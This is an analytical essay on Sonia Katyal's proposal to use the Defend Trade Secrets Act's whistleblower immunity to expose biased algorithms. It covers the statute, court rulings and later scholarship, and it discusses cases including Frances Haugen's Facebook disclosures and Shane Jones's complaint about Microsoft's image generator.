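# Sonia Katyal's case for whistleblower protection as a check on algorithmic harms

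## The problem Katyal identified and why she turned to employees

Sonia Katyal is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies the intersection of intellectual property and civil rights. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published in the UCLA Law Review, she argued that trade secrecy lets companies hide discriminatory software from the people it harms, and that the companies' own employees may be the best source of information about it. Other scholars had already written about biased data and secret code. Katyal connected both problems to whistleblower law, particularly a little-noticed immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites the article in its recommendations, the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026).

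### Discrimination that its victims cannot see

Designers train a machine learning model on past cases, adjusting it until its outputs match what happened in those cases. In an example Katyal takes from the researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, a company wants to predict which recruits will do well and trains a model on promotion records from an industry that systematically promoted men. The model will tend to favour men even if the records are accurate and nobody intended the bias. Deleting the column for sex may not help, since other variables can act as proxies for it. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a system that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group.

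Sometimes the fault lies in how people gathered the data. Katyal describes an international beauty contest with an AI judge, which drew 6,000 entries from more than a hundred countries. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, mainly because the training data included too few people of colour. Better data collection can often fix this. The problem is harder to fix when the data accurately reflect an unequal industry, because the remedy is political as much as technical.

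People harmed by algorithmic bias usually have no way of finding out. Katyal's example is job advertising on Facebook. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a charge with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, contending that a Facebook tool let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. A woman using Facebook would never learn that the advertisements existed. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," the ACLU's lawyer explained, and this made plaintiffs hard to find. Employers picked the male audience themselves, so this is not strictly a case of skewed training data. But a biased hiring model would also leave its victims unaware, and Katyal's argument depends more on that ignorance than on any particular cause of bias.

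### Why the code stays secret

Someone who suspects discrimination will want to examine the software, but intellectual property gets in the way. A patent would at least force some disclosure, because an inventor has to publish how the invention works in return for the right to exclude competitors. But in Katyal's account, two Supreme Court decisions, *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) and *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), essentially ended patent protection for programs like COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Copyright protects only the code as written, so it does little for a company whose value lies in the method.

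Information counts as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has economic value to its holder for that reason, and is subject to reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Katyal points out that nobody can tell whether a piece of code meets these conditions without looking at it, and looking at it may destroy the secret. So companies assert secrecy, and courts mostly defer to them. In one New Jersey case, a court did order a breathalyser maker to hand over its source code, which turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably would not have qualified as trade secrets. Nobody outside the companies can know how many other claimed secrets are like this.

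Outsiders can try to test a system without seeing its code, for instance by creating fake accounts and comparing what each is shown. Researchers who planned to do this on housing and employment sites feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, because their tests would break the sites' terms of service. In 2018 a federal court reassured them about most of their plans, but not about the fake accounts.

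### Private accountability

Katyal's premise was that state and federal legislators were reluctant to regulate algorithms by statute. She mentions the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights that President Obama proposed in 2012, which would have let consumers challenge and correct the data behind algorithmic decisions on credit and insurance. Congress never acted on it. She therefore looked for checks that could arise inside private industry, which she called private accountability. She still writes that rules requiring greater transparency are desirable. Her proposal is a second-best to legislation, and the case for relying on it would be weaker if legislators became willing to act.

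Katyal's programme begins with codes of conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had published seven principles, including awareness of possible bias, a way for people to contest decisions, and records good enough for an audit. Such codes are easy to adopt but only weakly binding, and Katyal accepts that they work best when regulators take part.

Her other tool for self-regulation is the human impact statement, modelled on the written assessments that environmental law requires for major projects. Before using a system, a company would identify the groups it might affect, study how statistical error affects each one, and ask whether any would be harmed. It would also compare less discriminatory designs and explain its choice. Later it would test the system again and refine it. Katyal would also make a "controller", separate from the programmers, responsible for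 compliance, an arrangement she borrows from European data protection law.

An evident weakness of this approach is that the company assesses itself. Katyal concedes that the statements could be slow and expensive to produce, and that without real commitment they can become a formality. Existing models give some support to this worry. Several American states prepare racial impact statements, which forecast how a criminal justice bill will affect minorities, but these are typically for information only, even when the forecast is bad. Katyal therefore wants a safeguard against self-interest in the drafting, and an employee who knows what the draft left out is the natural candidate to provide it.

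### The case for whistleblowers

Katyal adopts a definition of whistleblowing in which a current or former member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The law can support whistleblowers in three ways. Immunity from liability stops the company from winning a lawsuit over the disclosure. Anti-retaliation protection forbids the employer to dismiss or punish the worker, and often provides reinstatement and damages if the employer does. A reward pays the worker for coming forward, usually with a share of what the government recovers.

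An engineer with immunity alone could defeat a trade secret claim and still lose their job. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal statute in the United States protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation by default. They depend on a patchwork of statutes for particular industries and subjects, state law, and judge-made doctrines.

Katyal gives three reasons for using whistleblowers against algorithmic bias. One is the secrecy just described. Intellectual property protections keep outsiders from seeing the code and data, while employees already work with both. The result is an information asymmetry between what a company knows about its system and what anyone else can learn. Congress had already used whistleblowers to address this kind of problem in corporate fraud and environmental law.

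Another reason is that government increasingly relies on private systems in areas such as Medicaid, child support and voter registration. A private supplier can claim trade secrecy where the public might once have expected openness from an agency. Drawing on Orly Lobel, a legal scholar who has written extensively on whistleblowing, Katyal argues that the need to protect whistleblowers legally grows as government hands more to private parties.

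Katyal's remaining reason for turning to employees is that companies were trying to police bias themselves. Lobel had found that self-monitoring often needs whistleblower protection as a complement. She prefers that employees report internally first, and externally if the company does not respond.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, had already suggested research into whistleblower protection as a way of preventing AI misuse. Katyal cites the report and adds the application to civil rights and a specific piece of existing law.

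Katyal's opening example of a whistleblower is Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Wylie claimed to have come up with the idea of harvesting some 50 million Facebook profiles to target users with political advertisements based on their psychology. Wylie risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements by telling this story, and federal inquiries followed. Katyal takes the case to show that people will come forward without being paid. It does show that one person did, but the scandal concerned personal data and political manipulation rather than a biased model, and Wylie took it to a newspaper. She needs more systematic evidence to support the claim that employees are a dependable source.

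### What the fraud figures show

She finds it in research on fraud. Nearly 40 percent of frauds, she reports, first came to light through employee tips, against 16.5 percent through internal audit and 13.4 percent through management review. Her citation is to a newspaper, the San Francisco Chronicle, but the numbers match those in ACFE's *2016 Report to the Nations* (2016), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. There the first figure is 39.1 percent, and it covers tips from everyone: customers, vendors, competitors and anonymous callers as well as staff. Employees supplied 51.5 percent of the tips. Multiply the two and employee tips account for about 20 percent of cases, half of what Katyal reports. (The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some of the anonymous tipsters will have been employees.)

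Her ranking still holds after the correction, but only narrowly, because 20 percent is just above the share for internal audit. The newest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), supports it slightly better. Across 2,402 cases, tips uncovered 43 percent of frauds and employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly 24 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for internal audit and 13 percent for management review. Members of the association choose which cases to submit, so the samples aren't random, and they exclude frauds that nobody detected.

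The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) applied a stricter test in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, starting from shareholder lawsuits and reading about 800 news articles per case to work out who had set the exposure in motion. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. Employees accounted for 17 percent of the exposures, ahead of industry regulators and the media (13 percent each), auditors (10) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (7).

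Employees matter, but other people exposed most of these frauds. Dyck and colleagues support Katyal's explanation that employees are useful because they learn the relevant facts in the course of ordinary work, with almost no extra effort. Their findings on motive fit her case less well. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim between 15 and 30 percent of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent alleged that they had been fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, one of Katyal's models, had made any difference, though this result is tentative because their data ended only two years after the Act.

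### Would people report without a reward?

Katyal's answer relies on an experiment in Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). They told a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees about a company that was defrauding the government on a construction contract, overcharging and undersupplying at some risk to the public. Participants predicted what they and others would do under different legal regimes: a reward, protection for the reporter, a duty to report, or liability. When the wrongdoing offended people morally, a duty to report could be enough, and offering money sometimes reduced reporting. Material incentives had more influence when the wrongdoing seemed minor.

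These predictions are limited because the people making them had nothing to lose. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment at the Afghan Ministry of Education, provides some evidence from actual behaviour. Staff could confidentially report colleagues' absences, in some cases for money, and there too payment could backfire because people disliked profiting from harm to others. The healthcare figures may not contradict this, since the successful reward claimants in that sample collected $46.7 million on average, and a sum that large may well outweigh such scruples.

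The ACFE figures carry over least well to biased algorithms. ACFE defines occupational fraud as fraud against the employer, so the employer has every reason to welcome a tip. In the 2026 data, whistleblowers most often told their direct supervisor. A company whose hiring model disadvantages women may lose nothing by it, or even save money, so a supervisor there has much less reason to welcome a report. The corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, which are the source of the 17 percent figure, are a closer match because the company itself was the suspect.

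Bias is also harder to recognise than fraud. A bookkeeper who sees a forged invoice knows what it is, but disparate impact appears only when somebody compares outcomes across groups. The engineer who built the model may never have made that comparison, or may lack the data on race or sex to make it. Even after the comparison, it can be unclear whether the law has been broken. That uncertainty will produce mistaken reports as well as missed ones. In a laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found that protection increased reporting but also led to meritless claims, which made prosecutors less inclined to investigate.

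Katyal's comparative claim holds up better. A large accounting fraud tends to surface eventually, at least in the share price, whereas a job seeker who never saw the advertisement doesn't know there is anything to complain about. If anyone notices, it will probably be someone inside the company, but it is far less certain that this person will speak up. An engineer may well see a modest statistical disparity as less serious than a fraud that endangers the public. Feldman and Lobel found that material incentives mattered most for wrongs that seem minor, but the immunity on which Katyal builds her proposal offers no reward.

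## The 2019 proposal: trade secret immunity for disclosures about algorithms

Katyal argued that employees could report biased algorithms under an existing law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), and did not ask Congress for a new whistleblower law. The DTSA mainly helps companies by letting them sue in federal court over stolen secrets, but Congress added an immunity for people who disclose a secret to report lawbreaking.

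The idea came from Peter Menell, a colleague of Katyal's at Berkeley. Menell (2017), in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, argued that companies can use routine nondisclosure agreements to silence the people best placed to reveal illegal activity. The article proposed letting those people take a secret to a trusted intermediary, meaning a lawyer or government official with a duty to protect it. Katyal writes that Congress "allegedly" designed the immunity provision in part to follow this work. Menell says more directly that congressional staff took an interest in an early draft and that the immunity implements its proposals.

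### What the statute covers

The immunity is in section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It shields an "individual", who need not be an employee, from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law. (Katyal quotes a legal commentary according to which the section provides "liability" for such disclosures. That is a slip, and it reverses the meaning.)

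An individual can qualify for immunity by disclosing the secret in confidence to an attorney, or "directly or indirectly" to a federal, state or local official. The sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but the suspicion need not prove correct. Before 2016 the statute had a narrower exception, for reports to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. The current text drops the requirement of lawful authority and adds attorneys.

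The immunity also covers a secret disclosed in a complaint or other court document filed under seal. A worker who sues an employer for retaliation may give the secret to their attorney and use it in the case, but must file any document containing it under seal and may not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy document on reporting, in any new or updated contract that governs an employee's use of confidential information. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but cannot recover attorney's fees or exemplary damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. Katyal hopes the notice will make companies more attentive to the law in general. That seems optimistic, since the notice may be only a cross-reference in an employment contract.

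### An invented example

Suppose an engineer at a software company finds that a hiring model selects 30 percent of the women who apply and 50 percent of the men. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.6. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact. It doesn't prove that the model is illegal, because the employer may be able to justify the criteria. The engineer copies the selection figures, the source code and a sample of the training data, all of which the company treats as trade secrets.

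The engineer takes the copies to a lawyer, in confidence, to find out whether the company is breaking the law. The immunity covers this disclosure even if the lawyer concludes that the model is legal. The company can still bring claims that do not depend on trade secret law, and section 1833(b) does not stop it from dismissing the engineer.

The lawyer then sends the material to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. This disclosure is also protected as long as it is confidential, and the same rule would apply if the engineer sent the material directly or chose a state agency instead. Posting the code in a public comment to the agency would not be protected. If the matter reaches court, a complaint that reproduces the code is protected only if it is filed under seal.

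Someone will also have to run the model, which few employment lawyers can do. The text does not clearly protect a disclosure to an outside auditor, who is neither an attorney nor an official. The engineer could argue that an auditor working for the lawyer shares the lawyer's position, or that a report prepared for the agency is an "indirect" disclosure to it. A court might accept either argument, but the text does not settle the question.

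The DTSA immunity does not protect someone who gives the code to a journalist, however serious the bias. Christopher Wylie, Katyal's opening example of a whistleblower, went to a newspaper, so the immunity would not have covered any trade secrets he disclosed there.

### Katyal's five advantages and their difficulties

Katyal favors the immunity partly because it keeps the algorithm out of public view. Publishing an algorithm can destroy a company's trade secret, expose personal data or help people game the system. Under the DTSA, only the whistleblower, the lawyer and the government would see the algorithm, much as a judge might inspect documents in private.

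But they may not learn much from the source code. Katyal cites Christian Sandvig, a researcher who audits online platforms, for the point that nobody can predict what a model with many variables will do just by reading its code. The model may discriminate only when combined with a particular dataset, so investigators have to feed it data and study the results. In the hiring example, they would learn far more from the two selection rates than from the code. The engineer helps mainly by knowing that those figures exist and where to find them.

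The next advantage Katyal cites is that an insider with that knowledge starts the inquiry. Outside researchers have to guess what to test. She also expects few frivolous reports, because the statute offers only immunity and an employee has little reason to come forward without a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law.

Employees often can't tell whether the law has been broken. The statute handles this fairly well because it protects disclosures made to investigate a suspected violation, so an employee can ask a lawyer before accusing anyone. It doesn't help an employee who never suspects anything illegal.

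Third, Katyal argues that the people who receive the secret can be trusted with it. The Food and Drug Administration keeps manufacturing methods confidential when it reviews drug applications, and lawyers have professional duties of confidentiality. If the government did reveal a secret, the owner could sue for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. She concedes in a footnote that officials sometimes have discretion to release trade secrets under freedom of information law, though the owner can usually challenge the decision.

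A more serious risk is that employees will take too much. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), an employee who had a large number of confidential documents invoked the whistleblower policy of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The court said the policy did not entitle "disgruntled employees to pilfer a wheelbarrow" of proprietary papers. Algorithms make this problem worse because an investigator needs the training data as well as the code, and the training data for a hiring model may include the personal records of thousands of applicants. If an employee discloses only enough to look restrained, investigators may not have enough data to show the bias.

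The DTSA immunity is also attractive because the phrase "violation of law" is broad. Sarbanes-Oxley protects disclosures about particular kinds of corporate wrongdoing, whereas the immunity could cover a suspected breach of employment law, of the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, or of the privacy statutes for health, credit and education. This breadth suits algorithms, which can cause harms that fall under several areas of law. The immunity still doesn't cover harms that are legal, and Katyal accepts that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, has limits when applied to biased models.

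The last advantage Katyal claims is deterrence, which wouldn't require anyone to come forward. If any engineer might report a biased model, the company has a reason to fix it first. Katyal describes two cases to show the danger of trusting those who write the code. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and an Italian programmer may have helped to rig traffic lights to catch more drivers on red. She credits neither discovery to a whistleblower; in Italy, the unusual number of tickets drew official attention. The cases are good evidence that secret code can hide misconduct, but not that fear of an informant prevents it.

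Companies might also respond by letting fewer people see the code. Katyal quotes a lawyer's warning that "individuals cannot disclose if they have no access to the information." She cites no data on which response is more common. Restricting access seems cheaper than repairing a model, at least for a company confident that outsiders won't notice the bias.

### What Katyal would change

Katyal calls the immunity an imperfect first step. An employee who is immune under trade secret law can still face a claim over how they obtained the files under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that had also worried outside researchers. Craig (2018), in the *Journal of Legislation*, had pointed out the same gap. Katyal's clearest proposal for improving the DTSA immunity is to pair it with a similar whistleblower exception to the Act, or at least to exclude violations of a website's terms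 of service from the Act.

She is more tentative about outside auditors. In a footnote she suggests that extending immunity to experts who examine the secret "may at least be arguably warranted". She also wants to supplement the existing exemptions with "particular audit requirements", but does not say who would audit what. This is a pity, because an audit requirement might do more than any immunity to produce the comparison between groups that a finding of disparate impact depends on.

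Katyal notes that the statute does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics, watchdog groups or the public, but she doesn't ask Congress to add them. She regards the European Union's trade secrets directive as broader. Its exceptions for freedom of expression and for revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest can cover public disclosure. She doesn't recommend the directive for the United States. Doing so would have been awkward, since public disclosure gives up the secrecy that she counts among the immunity's advantages.

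### Dismissal

The statute's largest gap is that it does not protect whistleblowers from being fired. Katyal quotes Senator Charles Grassley, who co-sponsored the provision, describing it as another way to "prevent retaliation", but the only kind of retaliation it prevents is the trade secret lawsuit. Section 1833(b) lets a fired worker use the secret in a retaliation lawsuit, but the right to sue must come from another law.

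Title VII forbids employers to retaliate against workers who oppose discrimination, so the engineer in the example might be able to rely on it. Someone who reported a different kind of algorithmic harm might have no equivalent, given the patchwork of protections that LawAI describes. Katyal recognises that the trade secret statute provides only immunity, but she does not list protection against dismissal among her reforms.

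The omission matters even more if employees report internally first, as Orly Lobel recommends in work that Katyal relies on. Telling a manager who already has access to the code reveals no secret, so the DTSA immunity adds nothing at that stage, which is when the company finds out who is complaining.

### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported ruling went against the employee. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, spoke to the company's lawyers in September 2016 during an internal investigation of its claims practices. Later that week he removed boxes of documents and a laptop from the office. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to an attorney, who told Unum that they might be evidence in government inquiries. Unum sued for trade secret misappropriation and for conversion, the civil wrong of taking someone else's property.

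A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss *Unum Group v. Loftus*. It treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which a defendant must establish with facts, and found too few facts at that early stage. Loftus had not filed a whistleblower suit, and the court could not tell whether all the documents had gone to the attorney. The court ordered Loftus and the attorney to hand over the documents to it, destroy their copies, and share nothing with third parties without permission.

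Menell's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) criticized the decision. An immunity is meant to spare people the lawsuit itself, which can ruin even a defendant who wins. On Menell's reading, an employee who swears that the disclosure was confidential and for a permitted purpose should be free of the claim unless the employer produces concrete evidence to the contrary. Menell also pointed out that whistleblower cases normally begin before anyone files suit, and that the order apparently barred Loftus from taking the documents even to the government.

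This criticism is persuasive about the immunity's purpose, but the court did face a practical problem. Someone who takes boxes of files home may have several reasons, and before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, an employer can hardly have evidence of where the files went.

An employee did better in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), which the law firm Seyfarth Shaw described in *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018). Wendy Christian sued a former employer for sex and disability discrimination and produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents during discovery. The company countersued. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the trade secret claim because the only disclosure recent enough to fall under the DTSA was to Christian's attorneys. Her discrimination suit was already under way, so the court could see what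 the disclosure was for. The engineer in the hiring example would be in a weaker position before filing suit.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio gave the fullest analysis in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021). Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that helped the energy company FirstEnergy audit itself. After prosecutors indicted a leading Ohio politician in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded 57 files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies sued, alleging that this happened after Clearsulting had fired him. The court dismissed the trade secret claims without waiting for discovery.

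Several points in the opinion would help an engineer. The companies speculated that Pircio had other motives, but the court held that impure motives did not matter when nobody alleged that he had disclosed anything to anyone except the lawyer and the government. The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it. The court rejected this, reasoning that it would be nearly nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for handing over information but not for obtaining it. Because Pircio's employment contract incorporated the immunity, Clearsulting also could not use a breach of contract claim to punish the same conduct.

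Yet even this court agreed that the immunity is an affirmative defence. Pircio won early because the companies had attached to their complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer that closely followed the statute's wording. The court left Pircio's own wrongful dismissal claim, which depended on Ohio law, to the state courts.

Other employees had no such document. The Ohio court contrasted Pircio's case with *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), in which an employee alleging sex discrimination had used confidential material in complaints to a state agency. The judge there could not tell whether the complaints had been made in confidence, and let the company's claim continue. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), an employee had emailed company files to a personal account, and the court wanted discovery on whether the documents ever reached an attorney. In *Argos v. Young*, according to Mondaq's *Defend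 Trade Secrets Act Update*, the company's allegation that much of what the employee took had nothing to do with the whistleblower suit was enough to prevent an early dismissal. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah court protected disclosures to counsel and the Justice Department, but not the alleged use of the same secrets to compete for patients.

These are all trial court rulings, so they don't bind judges elsewhere, and most depended on what the court filings showed before discovery. But together they make the immunity much less reliable than its text suggests. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) advises companies not to concede that the immunity applies, because the whistleblower has to satisfy every requirement. Even an employee who wins may have to pay their own legal fees. Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* explains that a successful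 defendant can recover attorney's fees if the company brought its claim in bad faith, which is hard to show when the employee did take the documents.

### Computer-access law after *Van Buren*

Katyal's worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has become less pressing. The DTSA immunity expressly preserves liability for "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", and when she wrote, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether employees broke the Act by misusing files they had permission to open. The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2021, in the case of a Georgia police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone who may obtain information for certain purposes does not violate the Act by obtaining it for another, but does violate it by entering parts of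 a computer that are off-limits to them.

An engineer who works on the hiring model every day can therefore copy its code for a lawyer without breaking this Act, even if company policy forbids the copying. But the engineer could break it by opening a closed folder to find the applicants' sex, which is needed to calculate the ratio of 0.6. The Court did not decide whether a folder is off-limits only when a technical barrier protects it or also when a written policy does, a question that the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* discusses. State law can prohibit more. Ohio makes it a crime to use a computer network beyond one's authority, and the companies' claim under that statute was among the claims that the court in Pircio's case left undecided.

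*Van Buren* thus made Katyal's proposed exception much less necessary for employees with ordinary access, but no less necessary for employees who lack it. If companies respond to the DTSA by closing off their data, as she feared they might, more employees will lack access.

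## 2019 to 2024: later scholarship and the first AI lab whistleblowers

Whistleblower immunity has no effect until an employee comes forward. In a second 2019 article, *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, Katyal asked why so much code is secret. She argues that the law lets software owners claim copyright, patent and trade secret protection together, although copyright and patents are meant to spread ideas and trade secrecy is meant to withhold them. A company can copyright its code without disclosing it, and even software patents have seldom required the source code. Because patent protection was uncertain, secrecy became the safest choice. Katyal calls this a paradox because the secret code often has public origins and public effects. More than two-thirds of companies build proprietary software with open-source code, and governments use such software in parole and benefits decisions.

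Her remedy is "controlled disclosure", which varies how much of the code people see, who sees it and when. Before any dispute, the law could make owners choose one form of protection for each element of a program, though she worries that owners would then keep even more code secret. Governments could also demand openness in their contracts with suppliers. Once a dispute starts, a court could make the company specify what is secret and then give limited access, for instance to experts. These proposals are for software owners, courts and government buyers rather than employees.

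One of her examples does concern an employee. In 2005 Michael Lynn, an employee of Internet Security Systems, found a security flaw in the software that runs Cisco's routers. Cisco corrected it but, in Lynn's view, did too little to make customers update. Lynn planned to describe the problem at Black Hat, a security conference, and quit his job when Cisco objected. Cisco went to court, arguing that the talk might reveal trade secrets, and Lynn settled by agreeing not to spread the information. Even if the DTSA immunity had existed then, it would not have helped him, because he wanted to warn the public rather than an official, and a company that is slow to press customers to update may not be breaking any law.

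### Secrecy without a competitor

In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021), Katyal and Charles Tait Graves, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, widened the argument from code to trade secret law as a whole. In a traditional trade secret case, a company sues a departing employee or former business partner to keep its technology or customer information from a rival. Graves and Katyal collected cases in which no rival wanted the information. Companies had tried to withhold figures on workplace injuries and staff diversity from journalists. In 2020 the Treasury secretary defended withholding the names of businesses that received pandemic loans, saying they were proprietary information. Graves and Katyal call this kind of secrecy seclusion, because the company wants to avoid embarrassment or investigation rather than protect a competitive advantage.

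Trade secret law makes this easy because companies don't have to register their secrets, and a claim stands until a court rejects it, perhaps after years of litigation. Graves and Katyal argue that many of these claims should fail under the existing definition of a trade secret, because a competitor can't use information about a company's wrongdoing in its own business, and employing people doesn't give a company ownership of facts about them.

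This affects the hiring model that selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men. By their reasoning, the source code is a legitimate trade secret, but the two selection rates may not be. If they are not, the engineer could reveal the best evidence of bias without needing trade secret immunity. A court might disagree, since the rates also give some information about how the model works. The company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, which usually covers far more than trade secrets.

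Graves and Katyal found employers doing something similar. The DTSA immunity applies to claims under trade secret law, so some companies brought contract or tort claims against whistleblowers instead, presumably to get around it. The results varied. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2020), a federal court in California saw merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers who take documents in breach of a confidentiality agreement, and left the details for trial. In *Client Network Services v. Smith* (2017), a Maryland court said that a contract could not legally stop an employee from reporting a crime, but it let the company's claim continue because the employee hadn't reported one to the authorities.

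They suggest arguing that state trade secret law displaces a tort claim that merely repeats a trade secret claim. If the court agrees, the defendant regains the immunity. But this argument does little against contract claims, because the uniform statute behind most state trade secret laws expressly preserves them.

By 2021, Katyal was more guarded about the immunity, which she had called "extraordinarily promising" in 2019. She and Graves now described its results as mixed, though they still thought it a real achievement. They first propose that courts make companies identify each alleged secret precisely, and that courts give weaker claims less protection when the public interest is strong. They doubt that the existing penalty for bad-faith lawsuits will deter many companies.

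They also propose legislation. A general clause would have courts weigh the public interest against the strength of the secrecy claim and the risk of competitive harm. Narrower laws could allow disclosure of particular kinds of information, as about thirteen states had done for sexual harassment disputes after the #MeToo movement. None of this would stop an employer from dismissing a whistleblower, the problem Katyal had left unresolved in 2019.

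### Frances Haugen and Facebook

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and the Wall Street Journal. She told Congress that Facebook put profit before safety. Its algorithms ranked posts by how much engagement they were likely to attract, and Haugen said this fuelled hate and misinformation.

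A ranking system can do this without breaking any law. Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, therefore used securities law, as he explained in The Markup's interview *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). Haugen filed eight complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who file such complaints from retaliation, even if the agency never acts on them. It also entitles them to 10 to 30 percent of what the agency recovers using their information. Tye believed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protected her. The DTSA immunity would have covered any trade secrets Haugen sent to the SEC in confidence.

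Tye also maintained that no employer could lawfully block communications with the SEC or Congress, and said that Facebook had acknowledged this in its own confidentiality agreement. Haugen had no comparable statutory protection for giving documents to the Journal. The DTSA immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the federal appeals court that covers California had held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media. Facebook had taken no legal action by the time of the interview, but the likely publicity may have deterred it as much as the law did.

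Even the protected disclosures carried some risk. Haugen had left Facebook in May, and Tye could only predict that courts would apply the retaliation rules to a former employee. He feared that even a frivolous lawsuit would be devastating. Whistleblower Aid, his nonprofit, had already spent more than $250,000 on lawyers, security, travel and a team to redact the documents before Congress received them.

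Haugen's case supports Katyal's claim that insiders can reveal what outsiders can't. It gives weaker support to her choice of statute, because Haugen and Tye based their plan on laws that protect against retaliation, and much of the public learned about the documents through the newspaper.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, went to a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2024 Jones wrote to its chair, Lina Khan, about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that generates images from written prompts. Jones had tested the tool and found that it could produce violent and sexualised images even when the user hadn't asked for them. For instance, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced an image of a sexually objectified woman. Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and also wrote to the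 company's board.

Jones also gave the letter to the broadcaster CNBC and published it. Trade secret law was less important here than in Haugen's case because anyone with access to the tool could type the prompts and see the pictures, and describing them revealed little about the underlying model. If the letter contained a trade secret, the DTSA immunity could have covered a confidential copy sent to the FTC to report a suspected deceptive practice, but not the published copy.

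Protection against dismissal was less certain. The FTC Act has no whistleblower provision. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of listed companies with AI products, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Microsoft is listed, but a complaint that an image generator is unsafe for children does not obviously fit any of these categories. Jones might have had to recast it as a complaint about misleading investors, as Haugen did, or rely on state law.

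### Bloch-Wehba's criticism

In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (2024), Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, argues that technology companies control their information so tightly that legislators, regulators and the public have come to rely on leaks for crucial facts. Leaks lead to congressional hearings, new bills and critical press coverage. She wants more protection for whistleblowers, but considers their disclosures too partial to replace systematic transparency rules.

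She had already given her reasons in *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (2023), an essay adapted from the article before its publication. One is that the law affects what people disclose. If a statute protects employees who report financial fraud but not those who report data breaches, the public will probably hear more about fraud. Katyal's proposal partly addresses this problem, because the DTSA immunity covers a suspected violation of any law. But an employee who fears dismissal will still look for a statute that prevents it, and those statutes cover some kinds of wrongdoing better than others. This unevenness can distort disclosures, as when Haugen used securities law to raise concerns about hate and misinformation.

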